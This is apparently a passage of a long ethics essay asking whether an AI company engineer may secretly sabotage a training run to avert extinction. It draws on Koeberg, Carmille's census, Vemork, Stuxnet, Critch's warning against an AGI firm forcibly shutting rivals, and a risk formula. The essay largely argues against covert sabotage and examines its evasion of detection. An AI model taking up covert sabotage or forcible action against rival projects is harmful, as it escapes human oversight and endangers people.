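In the mathematical model, everyone's estimate is equally reliable, which is often false in practice. Forty passengers should not outvote a mechanic who has inspected their bus's brakes. Likewise, an engineer may be right to trust her own judgement over her colleagues' if she has seen an alarming test result that they don't know about.

Her advantage has to come from evidence that others lack, though, not from being more frightened by facts that everyone has. It shrinks once she shares that evidence, and if competent colleagues study it and remain unconvinced, she no longer knows more than they do. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had a 52-page document that the staff had not seen. They gave only a one-sentence reason for removing Altman, and so lost whatever support the document might have won them.

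#### A workforce chosen for its optimism

A better reason for the engineer to distrust a vote of her colleagues is that the company chose them and they chose the company. Suppose a hundred equally qualified people consider working on a new model. Sixty decide it is too dangerous and go elsewhere, and forty take the job. A vote among the forty could be unanimous even though most of the hundred thought the project should not exist. Resignations distort the vote further. When OpenAI closed her team, for example, Campbell left because she saw no other post there where she could do the work she cared about.

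Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a vote limited to those who can act is biased towards those who want to, because people who think an action wrong may never acquire the means to carry it out. They suggest it might be better to include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the decision would affect. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him, but the public might have voted for him. The 2013 version adds a case in which mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any of them can destroy by withdrawing. If the bosses learn to defer to one another, nobody else benefits.

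So the engineer is entitled to look beyond the company and should consider what qualified people would say if they had refused to work there, had left, or had never had a financial interest in the answer. But she must ask them whether any frightened employee should be allowed to secretly wreck a model. Plenty of people who think advanced AI might cause extinction could still say no, since they would have to live with every other employee's mistakes too. Many of the AI staff who signed the July 2026 letter did not even want a pause.

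#### The record of people who acted alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people are already too inclined to conform, and that those who refused to conform have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the United States, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. The philosophers concede that their principle might have made history worse on balance, though they suspect people remember the successes more readily than the failures.

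Tubman and Schindler knew without a forecast that people were suffering terrible wrongs, and the people who disagreed with them were often defending those wrongs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer to the engineer because he acted on a forecast. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he feared that Germany would build one first, and by the philosophers' account he set off Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, even though he was a conscientious expert acting on the best information he had.

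### Critch on stopping rivals by force

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related argument about companies in 2022. Some people worried about extinction had told him that the first company to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Otherwise, they reasoned, some less careful project would eventually kill everyone. Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that it would be unsafe to let every project continue. But he argued that this did not mean an AI company should attack the others, by sabotage or any other means.

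A company with surprising new abilities could instead demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help regulate the whole industry. Critch thought humanity might well need ways to disable runaway AI systems in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

He also thought such a plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out. Other organisations would be reluctant to cooperate with a company that might attack them. Rivals who heard of the plan, perhaps from former employees, would race harder and take more risks out of fear. Inside the company, new recruits who questioned the plan would look disloyal, and everyone would feel pressure to use a powerful system before somebody could stop them.

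Events in 2026 only partly support his hopes about outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed legislators, but no federal law had followed by early December. His point about trust does not depend on how quickly governments act, and it applies to employees as well as companies. One engineer's intention to sabotage a project does not damage trust while it stays secret. But if managers come to expect sabotage from people who fear extinction, they may stop hiring such people as safety researchers, or keep them away from the models they need to test.

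## Koeberg and the Vichy census: insiders with no lawful way to object

Hardly anyone now regrets that Rodney Wilkinson and René Carmille betrayed their employers' trust. Wilkinson bombed the South African nuclear power station where he worked. Carmille ran the statistics service of Vichy France, the regime that collaborated with Nazi Germany after France's defeat in 1940, and many people credit him with preventing the service's records from being used to identify Jews. Both men's governments gave the people they oppressed no lawful way to object, whereas the AI engineer lives in a democracy.

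### The bombing of Koeberg

Wilkinson, a former national fencing champion, found work as a draughtsman at the Koeberg nuclear plant near Cape Town while it was being built in the late 1970s. He opposed both nuclear power and apartheid. Davis (2020), in *The man who blew up Koeberg*, reports that he took the job to find a way to sabotage the plant, but in an interview published as Carrim's *Rodney Wilkinson*, he said that he had needed the money. He also warned that after so many retellings he might be remembering the story rather than the events.

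At first Wilkinson discussed acting with a few friends. Then he and his partner, Heather Gray, took copies of the building plans to Zimbabwe and gave them to the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that South Africa had banned in 1960. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), the ANC vetted the couple and showed the plans to Soviet and Western nuclear scientists. Mac Maharaj, one of the ANC's leaders, eventually proposed that Wilkinson carry out the attack himself. The ANC was hardly neutral, but its leaders knew more about such attacks than Wilkinson did and could have refused. That gave him a check on his judgement that an engineer who tells nobody lacks.

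Four bombs exploded on 18 and 19 December 1982, damaging electrical cables and other equipment in both reactor buildings. They hurt nobody.

The cost and the length of the delay are uncertain. In 1982 the press expected repairs to cost 450–500 million rand and the plant to be delayed by up to ten months. Van Wyk notes that by 1999 a newspaper was reporting a cost of almost 500 million rand and a delay of 18 months. Later accounts tend to repeat the longer delay. The Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* gives $519 million, which is a similar sum because the rand was then worth nearly a dollar. The bombs may not have caused all of the delay, since the United States was also withholding fuel it had enriched for the plant.

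Koeberg's two units began commercial operation in 1984 and 1985 and supply about 5% of South Africa's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Long-term safety at Koeberg assessed*. The regulator has licensed the first unit until 2044 and the second until November 2045. Wilkinson never expected to stop the project. He told Davis that the plant was too big to damage permanently, so the attack "had to be a political statement".

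### Carmille and the missing answers

Carmille was an army administrator and an expert on punched cards, which machines could sort by the position of their holes. In July 1941 his service ran an occupational census in which it asked each person whether they were Jewish. With the answers on cards, officials could have used machines to identify Jews.

In the popular version of the story, which many English-speaking readers learned from Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), Carmille stalled for years, made sure that nobody ever punched the answers to that question, and saved untold numbers of people. Some writers now call him one of the first ethical hackers.

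Parts of his resistance are well established. He secretly used his service's records to prepare for remobilising the French army, and he worked with a Resistance intelligence network. German security police arrested him in Lyon in February 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

The evidence about the census question that identified Jews is more ambiguous. In 1941 Carmille offered the Vichy office for Jewish affairs his service's help with a separate census of Jews. His defenders think he wanted control of the work so he could delay it, but a willing collaborator would have made the same offer. The personal identification number he introduced, the forerunner of France's social security number, also had codes for Jews and Muslims in Algeria. The claim that he deliberately kept the answers to the census question off the cards seems to rest largely on later accounts,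 including those of his son Robert. Wartime shortages of staff and equipment could also have left that work undone.

Claims about lives saved are weaker still. French police rounded up Jews in Paris in 1942 using a card index compiled from an earlier census, which the Germans had ordered in 1940. Carmille could not protect people already in that index by leaving information off his own cards.

Black contrasts France, where the Germans and their French helpers deported about a quarter of the Jewish population, with the Netherlands, which had excellent population registers and where about three-quarters were deported. But Jews in France also had more places to hide, the Germans did not occupy the south for two years, and Vichy became less cooperative after bishops and the public protested in 1942. Carmille may have denied the persecutors a second, more convenient list, which would have been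 worth doing, but nobody knows how many people this saved.

### The five questions

Both men faced a serious wrong. Carmille could not have known in July 1941 that deportations to death camps would begin the following year, but Vichy had already driven Jews out of many professions and interned thousands of foreign Jews. He could justify withholding a list from such a government without predicting genocide.

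The target was much less closely connected to the wrong at Koeberg than in the Vichy census, where a list of Jews was a tool for finding them. Abdul Minty, an anti-apartheid campaigner, later said that the ANC had "always believed" the civilian nuclear programme was a cover for weapons. South Africa did build six nuclear bombs, but with uranium enriched at another site, and van Wyk notes that Koeberg was under international safeguards. The plant served apartheid mainly as a source of electricity and prestige.

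Whether the bombing worked depends on the aim. Wilkinson wanted to show that the regime was vulnerable, and the bombing did so, making headlines around the world. According to South African History Online's *ANC attacks Koeberg nuclear power station*, the ANC also meant to warn off foreign investors. Yet in 1983 American exports of technical and maintenance services for Koeberg came to $50 million. The South African government responded partly by stepping up its raids on neighbouring countries. Apartheid ended in 1994 after decades of strikes, sanctions and unrest, and how much this one bombing contributed is unknown.

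#### Precautions and luck

Proportionality was a serious problem for Wilkinson, because a bomb at a working nuclear plant could have contaminated a large populated area. The ANC said it had asked nuclear experts in Europe to confirm that the explosions would not endanger civilians. In Carrim's *Heather Wilkinson*, Gray says she set two conditions of her own: the reactors must not yet contain uranium, and the bombs must go off in the early hours of a weekend.

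These precautions made deaths much less likely, but some danger remained, and Wilkinson was also lucky. Enriched uranium had been on the site for months, although out of the bombs' reach. Two of the four explosions came at 8.40 and 11.24 on the Saturday morning, hours after the first, which had presumably brought people to the plant.

His reputation may depend on that luck. Renfrew Christie, an academic who had spied on Koeberg for the ANC, told the Center for Public Integrity that most South Africans still see Wilkinson as a hero, and that "the crucial thing was that nobody was hurt". Gray thinks the attack would have been worth a death, though she told Carrim she had never properly considered the question before. If a guard had died, the plan would have been no better or worse, but fewer people would probably admire it. Later public approval is therefore a poor test of whether an act of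 sabotage was justified at the time.

If Carmille did leave answers off the cards, he endangered hardly anyone except himself and his staff. French people lost nothing they were entitled to when the state failed to sort them by ancestry.

#### Other means and accountability

The apartheid state imprisoned Christie for about seven years for giving the ANC information about the country's energy and nuclear projects. White opposition politicians could demand an inquiry into the bombing, but the black majority could not vote for parliament or legally join the ANC. In Vichy France, parliament no longer met and the government censored the press.

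Carmille could have resigned, but he was replaceable, and the regime could have given his machines to someone more willing. That was a reason to stay, but it excuses him only if he really did obstruct the work, because an official who stays to prevent harm and then runs an efficient service has helped the regime.

The ANC claimed the Koeberg bombing within a day or so, so the public knew that it was a political attack and who had ordered it. The ANC's word was not wholly reliable, since it had also claimed a fire at the plant in July 1982 that the management said it had not caused. Wilkinson's name stayed secret until a leak in 1995, and he told Davis that he would have preferred to remain anonymous. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999), which could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes, granted it to both Wilkinson and Gray. By 1999 the ANC governed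 the country and Wilkinson had worked for its intelligence service, so disclosure harmed him far less than it would have in 1982.

Carmille died before he could explain himself. He had good reason to be secretive, but his secrecy makes it hard for historians to tell whether the census answers went missing through deliberate resistance or delay.

### Why exclusion matters

People normally owe some respect to political decisions they dislike because they had a chance to influence them and will get another. Black South Africans had no such chance, and a government that denies people the vote and imprisons those who organise against it cannot fairly complain that they failed to use the proper channels. This argument from exclusion explains why Rawls's demand for patient appeals to the majority, which he made for a nearly just society, has so little force here.

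Wilkinson, however, was white and could vote, and nobody was hunting Carmille for his ancestry, so their own exclusion cannot have justified their sabotage. They acted on behalf of people whom the state had shut out, just as defence of others allows a third party to step in for a victim. An insider may rely on the argument even if she has every political right herself, provided the people she is protecting do not.

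Exclusion from lawful ways to object does not justify sabotage unless the target is also suitable. If Wilkinson had wrecked a hospital that admitted only white patients, he would have attacked the same unjust system but harmed the patients.

The timing of the harm also matters. Before the war, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. Suppose a clerk had burned one in 1935 because he feared a future government would misuse it. His fear would have been correct, and he might have saved many lives. But the Netherlands was a democracy, nobody was using the register to hunt anyone, and the clerk could have campaigned to remove the question about religion. Burning a public record would have been very hard to justify on what he could have known then, but easy to justify five years later, when the country was under German occupation.

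### The AI employee as the clerk of 1935

An engineer who fears an AI model still being built is in a situation closer to the Dutch clerk's than to Carmille's. The catastrophe she expects has not begun, and informed people disagree about whether it will. Her fellow citizens can vote, sue the company and read what its critics publish. The lawful routes AI staff have for objecting have been slow and have sometimes harmed those who used them, but no AI employee has gone to prison for seven years for describing a danger.

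Her case is stronger than Wilkinson's in one respect. If she is right, the model she wants to disable would itself do the killing, so it is tied to the harm much more closely than a power station was to apartheid.

She could add that the clerk's case shows the danger of waiting. By the time the threat to Dutch Jews was obvious, there was no longer a lawful way to remove the registers. Extinction would be worse in this respect, because nobody would be left to try again, as people who lose an ordinary vote can at the next election. This is a good reason to act early, but people who act early have weaker evidence. The clerk looks wise only because the invasion came. Another clerk could have feared a disaster that never happened and burned records that people needed to claim pensions or prove where they were born.

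### People who have no vote on AI

The engineer can also argue that most of the people she wants to protect have no vote. If she works in the United States, about 96% of the people human extinction would kill live in other countries. Neither they nor people not yet born can vote for the American officials who might regulate her employer. On this view, the rest of the world has no more democratic say in a decision to risk human extinction than black South Africans had in Koeberg.

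There is a lot of truth in this objection. A majority in one country has no right to risk everyone else's lives, and a lawful licence from its government would not make the risk fair. Wilkinson's case shows that the engineer's own vote does not answer the objection either.

But lacking a vote cannot by itself justify sabotage, because foreigners and future people lack a vote on almost everything a country does. Its interest rates affect jobs abroad, and its public debt will fall on children and people not yet born. If lacking a vote were enough, an insider would be justified in sabotaging a central bank. Apartheid went beyond this kind of exclusion because it denied people a say over the laws they lived under, kept them powerless by force and did so for the benefit of those who could vote.

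If AI caused human extinction, voters in an AI company's home country would die with everyone else, so when they protect themselves they protect foreigners too. White South Africans, by contrast, could vote for apartheid and expect to live comfortably under it. Voters and foreigners still have different interests in how much risk to accept, because the home country may collect most of the profits and military advantages of AI while the danger is worldwide. A voter might accept a 1% risk that a farmer in Bangladesh, who gains much less, would refuse. Foreigners' exclusion from the vote therefore gives the engineer a real complaint about the level of risk, though a weaker one than the ANC's complaint about apartheid.

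She must also know what the excluded people want. Black South Africans had made their opposition to apartheid clear for decades through strikes, petitions and organisations that the state then banned, but nobody has asked the farmer in Bangladesh whether the engineer may act for him. He would certainly object to being killed, but he might also want the medicines that an advanced model could help develop, or think her 10% estimate is wrong.

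Future people cannot be consulted. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who never exist. The engineer does not need to settle this, since protecting the eight billion people alive today is reason enough to prevent extinction.

Foreigners, unlike future people, have governments that can act for them. Those governments can restrict a company's access to their markets, negotiate with its home country or publish evidence of their own. The engineer's concern for people abroad therefore gives her reason to first get her evidence to someone who represents them, by a lawful route if one exists. Sabotage on their behalf would still have to be a last resort.

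An employee on an AI project could be in a position much closer to Carmille's without relying on a forecast of extinction. Suppose a dictatorship is already interning members of a minority and orders her to build a system to identify the rest. Its courts will not hear the victims, and anyone who objects disappears. She would know what the system was for without estimating any probabilities. If she could make it fail without endangering anyone else, few people would expect her to disclose the sabotage.

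## Vemork and Natanz: how much delay sabotage bought

An engineer who ruins a training run cannot expect to stop AI, just as Rodney Wilkinson never expected his bombs to stop Koeberg for good. At most she delays it, so the value of her sabotage depends on how long the delay lasts and what other people do with it. Two secret campaigns against nuclear programmes offer some evidence of how long such delays last. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which supplied German nuclear researchers. More than sixty years later, the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Both campaigns had inside help, and the governments that ran them had far more money and information than one employee has, so she probably could not expect better results.

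### Four attacks on Vemork

Heavy water contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. German scientists wanted heavy water as a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that uranium can sustain a chain reaction. A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water, and extracting it took enormous amounts of electricity. Before the war, only the company Norsk Hydro produced it in industrial quantities, at its hydroelectric site at Vemork. Within about a month of invading Norway in 1940, the Germans ordered a fivefold increase in output, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations*.

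Two of the people who knew the heavy-water unit best helped the Allies attack it. Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor who had helped design it, passed information to the British and fled to Britain in 1941. Jomar Brun, who managed it, sent plans to London, according to Hydro's own company history, *1943*. In some accounts, staff also quietly held down production, but it is unclear how much less heavy water the Germans got as a result.

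The Allies then tried four times to cut off the supply.

| Operation | Deaths | Direct loss | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| British glider landing, 19 November 1942 | 41 soldiers and airmen | None | None |
| Norwegian commando raid, 28 February 1943 | None | The cells that concentrated the heavy water, and about 500 kg of it | Stopped for about five months |
| American bombing, 16 November 1943 | 21 or 22 Norwegian civilians | About 60 kg, with severe damage to the factory and power station | The Germans gave up production at Vemork |
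| Sinking of a ferry, 20 February 1944 | 14 Norwegian civilians and 4 German soldiers | A cargo equivalent to about 600 kg | None, because production had already ended |

The five-month figure comes from the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995). He says the plant itself was out of action for only six to eight weeks. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017) says it was running again by May. These accounts are compatible if the rebuilt plant needed a few more months to produce finished heavy water. Brun later calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons from Vemork during the war, about half of what it might have received without the attacks.

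The Americans dropped more than 700 bombs on Vemork, but only about 18 hit the plant, and they did little damage to the heavy-water equipment in the cellar. Tronstad had warned against bombing for this reason and because it endangered the people living nearby, and one bomb did hit a shelter. Yet this was the attack that ended production, because the Germans expected more raids and decided that Vemork was no longer worth the trouble. They might have decided differently if they had been relying on the plant for a weapon.

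### The bomb Germany had already given up

Many people believe the Vemork saboteurs kept the atomic bomb from Hitler. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Sneak Attack by Norway's Skiing Soldiers Deprived Nazis of Atomic Bomb* suggests that the months of delay may have prevented a German victory.

Most historians of the German programme do not think sabotage prevented a German bomb. In the winter of 1941–42, the German army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take huge resources and would not be ready soon, so the army kept the research at laboratory scale. Walker concludes in *Nazis and the Bomb* that Germany failed to build a bomb because its leaders "did not really try". The armaments minister, Albert Speer, had dropped the idea by the autumn of 1942, before the glider raid on Vemork. Grimnes finds that Norwegian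 heavy water played no part in that decision.

The attacks did hinder a smaller project to build a reactor, which might have powered submarines or produced radioactive poison. The Germans had only enough heavy water for one or two large experiments at a time and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Grimnes thinks the shortage was probably one cause of that failure, along with the project's low priority and the Allied bombing of Germany.

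The Allies knew almost none of this when they decided, in the spring of 1942, to attack. They knew that a bomb was possible, that German scientists were capable of working on one, and that Germany wanted a great deal more heavy water. Given what a German bomb would have meant, that was enough to justify a wartime raid on a factory. The later attacks are harder to defend. From the spring of 1943 the British increasingly believed that Germany did not expect to have a bomb in time for the war, but the bombing and the ferry sinking went ahead and killed about 36 civilians. Secrecy made it harder to reconsider, because officials who had signs that Germany had abandoned the bomb kept them from others involved in the campaign.

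The same problem is worse for a saboteur working alone, because she can ask few people whether the danger is still as great as she thought. The engineer might settle on her 10% estimate in March and ruin the run in September, after tests have made the model look much safer or much more dangerous.

Fear of a German bomb also sped up the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. Robert Furman, who ran the project's foreign intelligence, said it "was built on fear" that the enemy would get there first. But Germany had largely dropped out of the race. AI companies may be making similar mistakes about their rivals, and secretly ruining one company's training run would not correct them, because its rivals would not know it had fallen behind.

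### Natanz

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the form needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Stuxnet, malicious software that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the plant's control systems even though they were not connected to the internet. University College Cork's *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) puts the loss at over 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then installed, and notes that the attack went undetected for months. During that time the Iranian staff, much like the engineer's colleagues, were looking for a fault in equipment that somebody was deliberately wrecking.

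According to Dutch press reports, Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, who helped get the software into the plant. He died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai in January 2009, so nobody can ask him what he believed he was doing. Stuxnet reportedly did most of its damage after his death, so it is unclear how much of that damage depended on him.

Estimates of the delay differ widely. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly thought the attack had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. An article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ also argues that it delayed the programme and hurt its momentum, because centrifuges are hard to replace in large numbers. Jon Lindsay, a researcher quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, thinks the attack at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

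Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack may even have helped Iran. She analysed data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Natanz, and found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. According to a summary of her reasoning in Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have noticed, and after it was discovered in 2010 the number of centrifuges rose and production increased over the following year. By the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

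This growth in the stock makes a long delay less plausible, but Stuxnet may still have had some effect, because the stock might have grown even faster without it. Iran might also have fixed its weaknesses even if nobody had exploited them.

Barzashka's more worrying point, quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, is that Iran was increasing its weapons potential while the rest of the world thought the programme had suffered a setback. Disguised sabotage of an AI company could give outsiders the same false comfort. A regulator who hears that the company's latest model has failed may conclude that the technology is progressing more slowly than people feared and that new rules can wait.

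Later attacks on Natanz show how a programme can escalate in response to sabotage. An explosion in April 2021, which most observers blame on Israel, cut the plant's power and damaged thousands of centrifuges during talks on reviving an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than its previous maximum of 20%. It also restricted inspectors' access. In June 2025 American forces attacked Natanz and two other sites. US officials claimed a delay of about two years, while a leaked American intelligence report estimated a few months. Estimates differed this much even with access to satellites and spies, so an engineer should not be confident in predicting how much one ruined training run would delay an AI project.

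### Whether someone else would do the work

Replaceability is the extent to which others would do the same work if one person, team or company stopped. Vemork was unusually hard to replace. Walker says that by the time it stopped producing, Germany could no longer start making its own heavy water, or pure graphite, which also works as a moderator. But the saboteurs had denied heavy water to one government for a while, and other governments could still build the bomb. The Americans used graphite to reach a chain reaction without Vemork. After the war, Norway sold France seven tons of heavy water, almost three times what Germany had received. That heavy water helped the French build the reactor that began their route to nuclear weapons.

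Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI is far easier to replace. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments prevent anyone from building it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, he argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, even for someone willing to abandon every moral scruple. Most of his argument also applies to secret sabotage, though he was not writing about it.

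He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people at risk, because everyone would still "end up 100% dead after slightly more time." He says Google would replace the head of Google DeepMind if that person tried to close it. If Google's founders gave up AI, their researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy its unused chips. If a researcher died before making an important discovery, someone else would make it, perhaps a few months later.

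Local action can work against a harm like climate change because each blocked coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI is different because a single project anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban with one exception would fail. He wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Countries would use force to uphold it if necessary, but they would announce the rules beforehand so that everyone could avoid that by obeying them. Stuxnet gave its targets no such chance, and neither would secretly ruining a training run.

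He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. One reader objected that the comparison misses the reasoning of someone who attacks Altman, since Altman does contribute to the race. The engineer could say the same about the model she wants to ruin, which may be dangerous and may be finished sooner without her sabotage.

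### What the extra time is for

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the best case for delay, arguing that if Google were winning the race, closing its AI laboratory might give the world several months to pass global laws or find a way to make AI safe. Yudkowsky's own plan also needs time, because countries would have to negotiate a treaty, agree on inspections and find the chips. If they were two months from finishing when a dangerous model was one month from completion, delaying the model could let them finish first.

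His argument shows that sabotage alone cannot remove the danger, which is different from showing that extra time is worthless.

Natanz partly supports this reply. Diplomacy slowed the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium when Iran agreed in November 2013 to freeze parts of its programme while talks continued. George W. Bush, who started the sabotage campaign as president, reportedly believed it was the only way to keep Israel from attacking Iran's nuclear sites. If the sabotage did persuade Israel to wait, it helped give diplomats time to reach that agreement. Delay at Vemork would have been even more valuable had Germany been close to a bomb, because the advancing Allied armies were bringing the end of the war nearer.

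An engineer who sabotages an AI project can't count on an army arriving to end it. In July 2026, AI staff had to ask the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI down, which suggests that an enforceable agreement would take far longer than the delay from one ruined training run. Safety researchers may make better use of a short delay, but only if they have work to finish and the company lets them finish it. Managers could just as easily assign them to repair the model.

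Competition also limits how much time she can gain. Suppose her company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and the ruined run sets it back six months. The world gains only two months, because the rival will have built an equally advanced model by then. If her company is in second place, the world may gain no time.

### A model of the change in risk

A simple formula helps to separate these considerations. It gives the amount by which sabotage would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points:

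*s* × (*d* × *r* − *q* × *g*) − *c* × *b*

- *s* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds.
- *d* is the number of months by which it delays the most advanced AI.
- *r* is the risk that each month of delay removes.
- *q* is the chance that a more reckless rival takes the lead as a result.
- *g* is the risk added if that happens.
- *c* is the chance that someone exposes the sabotage.
- *b* is the risk added by the backlash.

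The part in brackets counts only if the sabotage succeeds. The backlash is outside the brackets because the company may catch the saboteur even if the sabotage fails. Similarly, the failed glider landing at Vemork alerted the Germans to Allied interest in the plant.

The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose the sabotage has an even chance of success and would gain two months, each of which removes 0.1 points of risk. There is a 20% chance that a more reckless rival takes the lead, which would add two points. The chance of exposure is 80%, and the backlash would add half a point. The result is

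0.5 × (2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2) − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.5

The minus sign means that sabotage raises the risk by half a percentage point, for example from 10% to 10.5%.

Now suppose that each month removes a full point, that the chance of a reckless rival taking the lead is 10%, and that the chance of exposure is 30%. Everything else stays the same:

0.5 × (2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

With the second set of numbers, the risk falls by 0.75 percentage points, or 60 million fewer expected deaths among eight billion people. The first set implies 40 million more. The engineer could believe either set without being obviously unreasonable.

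Three of the numbers changed between the two cases, and they do not matter equally.

| Assumptions | *r* | *q* | *c* | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.1 | 20% | 80% | Rises by 0.5 points |
| Only the value of a month improves | 1 | 20% | 80% | Falls by 0.4 points |
| Only the rival and exposure risks improve | 0.1 | 10% | 30% | Rises by 0.15 points |
| Second case | 1 | 10% | 30% | Falls by 0.75 points |

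With these figures, whether sabotage helps or harms depends on the value of a month of delay. In the first case, the risk would still rise by 0.1 points even if there were no chance of exposure, because the danger from a reckless rival outweighs the benefit of the delay.

For sabotage to break even in the first case, each month of delay would have to remove 0.6 percentage points of risk. At that rate, a 10% risk would disappear in under 17 months, and at the full point per month assumed in the second case, it would disappear in ten. Someone who thinks ordinary safety research is progressing that fast has little reason to be desperate. A rate that high is more plausible for a short, exceptional period, such as the last weeks before a treaty takes effect.

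#### The numbers nobody can measure

The engineer may know from her work roughly how likely she is to succeed and how long repairs would take. She may have some idea of how the company investigates failures. But no one can measure *r*, *g* or *b* well.

Researchers can't measure how much an extra month of safety work reduces the risk of human extinction from AI, because they have no past cases to study. To estimate *g*, the employee would have to compare her employer's caution with a rival's, probably without having worked at both. She may have the sign wrong, because a change of leader reduces the risk if the new leader is more careful than her company. Employees are likely to think their own company is the careful one, though, and an employee who thinks the rival is safer could apply for a job there.

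Campaigns of environmental sabotage provide some evidence about the likely backlash from the public, politicians and other companies, but for AI there are mostly predictions. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks on developers would move talent and money to better-protected places, push frightened executives to go faster, and give companies an excuse to cancel outside audits. Another of its predictions is that employees who raised concerns might be seen as security threats. The essay is about violence, and a ruined training run would frighten people much less than an attempted murder. But its prediction about employees seems, if anything, more likely to come true after insider sabotage, because the saboteur would be an employee.

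One critic of the essay replied that a separate extreme group need not damage the mainstream's reputation. That may be true of strangers who attack a data centre, but a company's safety staff would find it harder to distance themselves from a colleague who had sat in their meetings.

The formula also leaves out every benefit and harm except catastrophe. If extinction were certain, two more months of life for eight billion people would be worth a great deal, even if nobody used the time well. But the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model will not kill everyone. If it doesn't, patients wait two months longer for any treatment it might help discover.

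She could at least find out something about *r* without telling anyone her plan. She could ask the company's safety researchers what they would do with two more months, and whether managers would let them do it.

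## English machine-breakers and the Industrial Workers of the World

Nobody has measured the backlash that sabotage at an AI company would cause, but economists have measured whether machine-breaking in England around 1830 slowed the spread of a machine and how it changed the votes of people living nearby. The Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), an American union founded in 1905, is also a useful case because governments nearly destroyed it, partly for advocating sabotage, although they could prove very little damage.

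### The Luddites and the Swing riots

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly taken a hammer to a stocking frame, a knitting machine. The Swing rioters were farm labourers who rioted mostly between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. They destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, and burned barns and haystacks. Many of the threatening letters that farmers received were signed by an equally imaginary "Captain Swing".

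Luddism began in the hosiery and lace trades around Nottingham and spread in 1812 to woollen workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, estimates that the first Midlands bands broke about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, and that the early attacks in all three regions caused perhaps £100,000 of damage. The Luddites generally attacked only machines that were new or threatened jobs.

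The English machine-breakers had few lawful ways to bargain. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and, despite workers' appeals, had repealed many of the laws regulating wages and apprenticeships. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook feature, describes the movement as "collective bargaining by riot".

In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had when he began fighting Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, many of them for crimes that already carried the death penalty, such as murder, and transported dozens more to Australia. After the Swing riots, courts passed 252 death sentences but carried out only 19. By Horn's count, they also transported more than 200 machine-breakers and imprisoned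 nearly 650 people. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had killed two people in total.

### Whether threshing machines caused the riots

Before threshing machines, threshing by hand provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They identified threshing machines from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, then compared their locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

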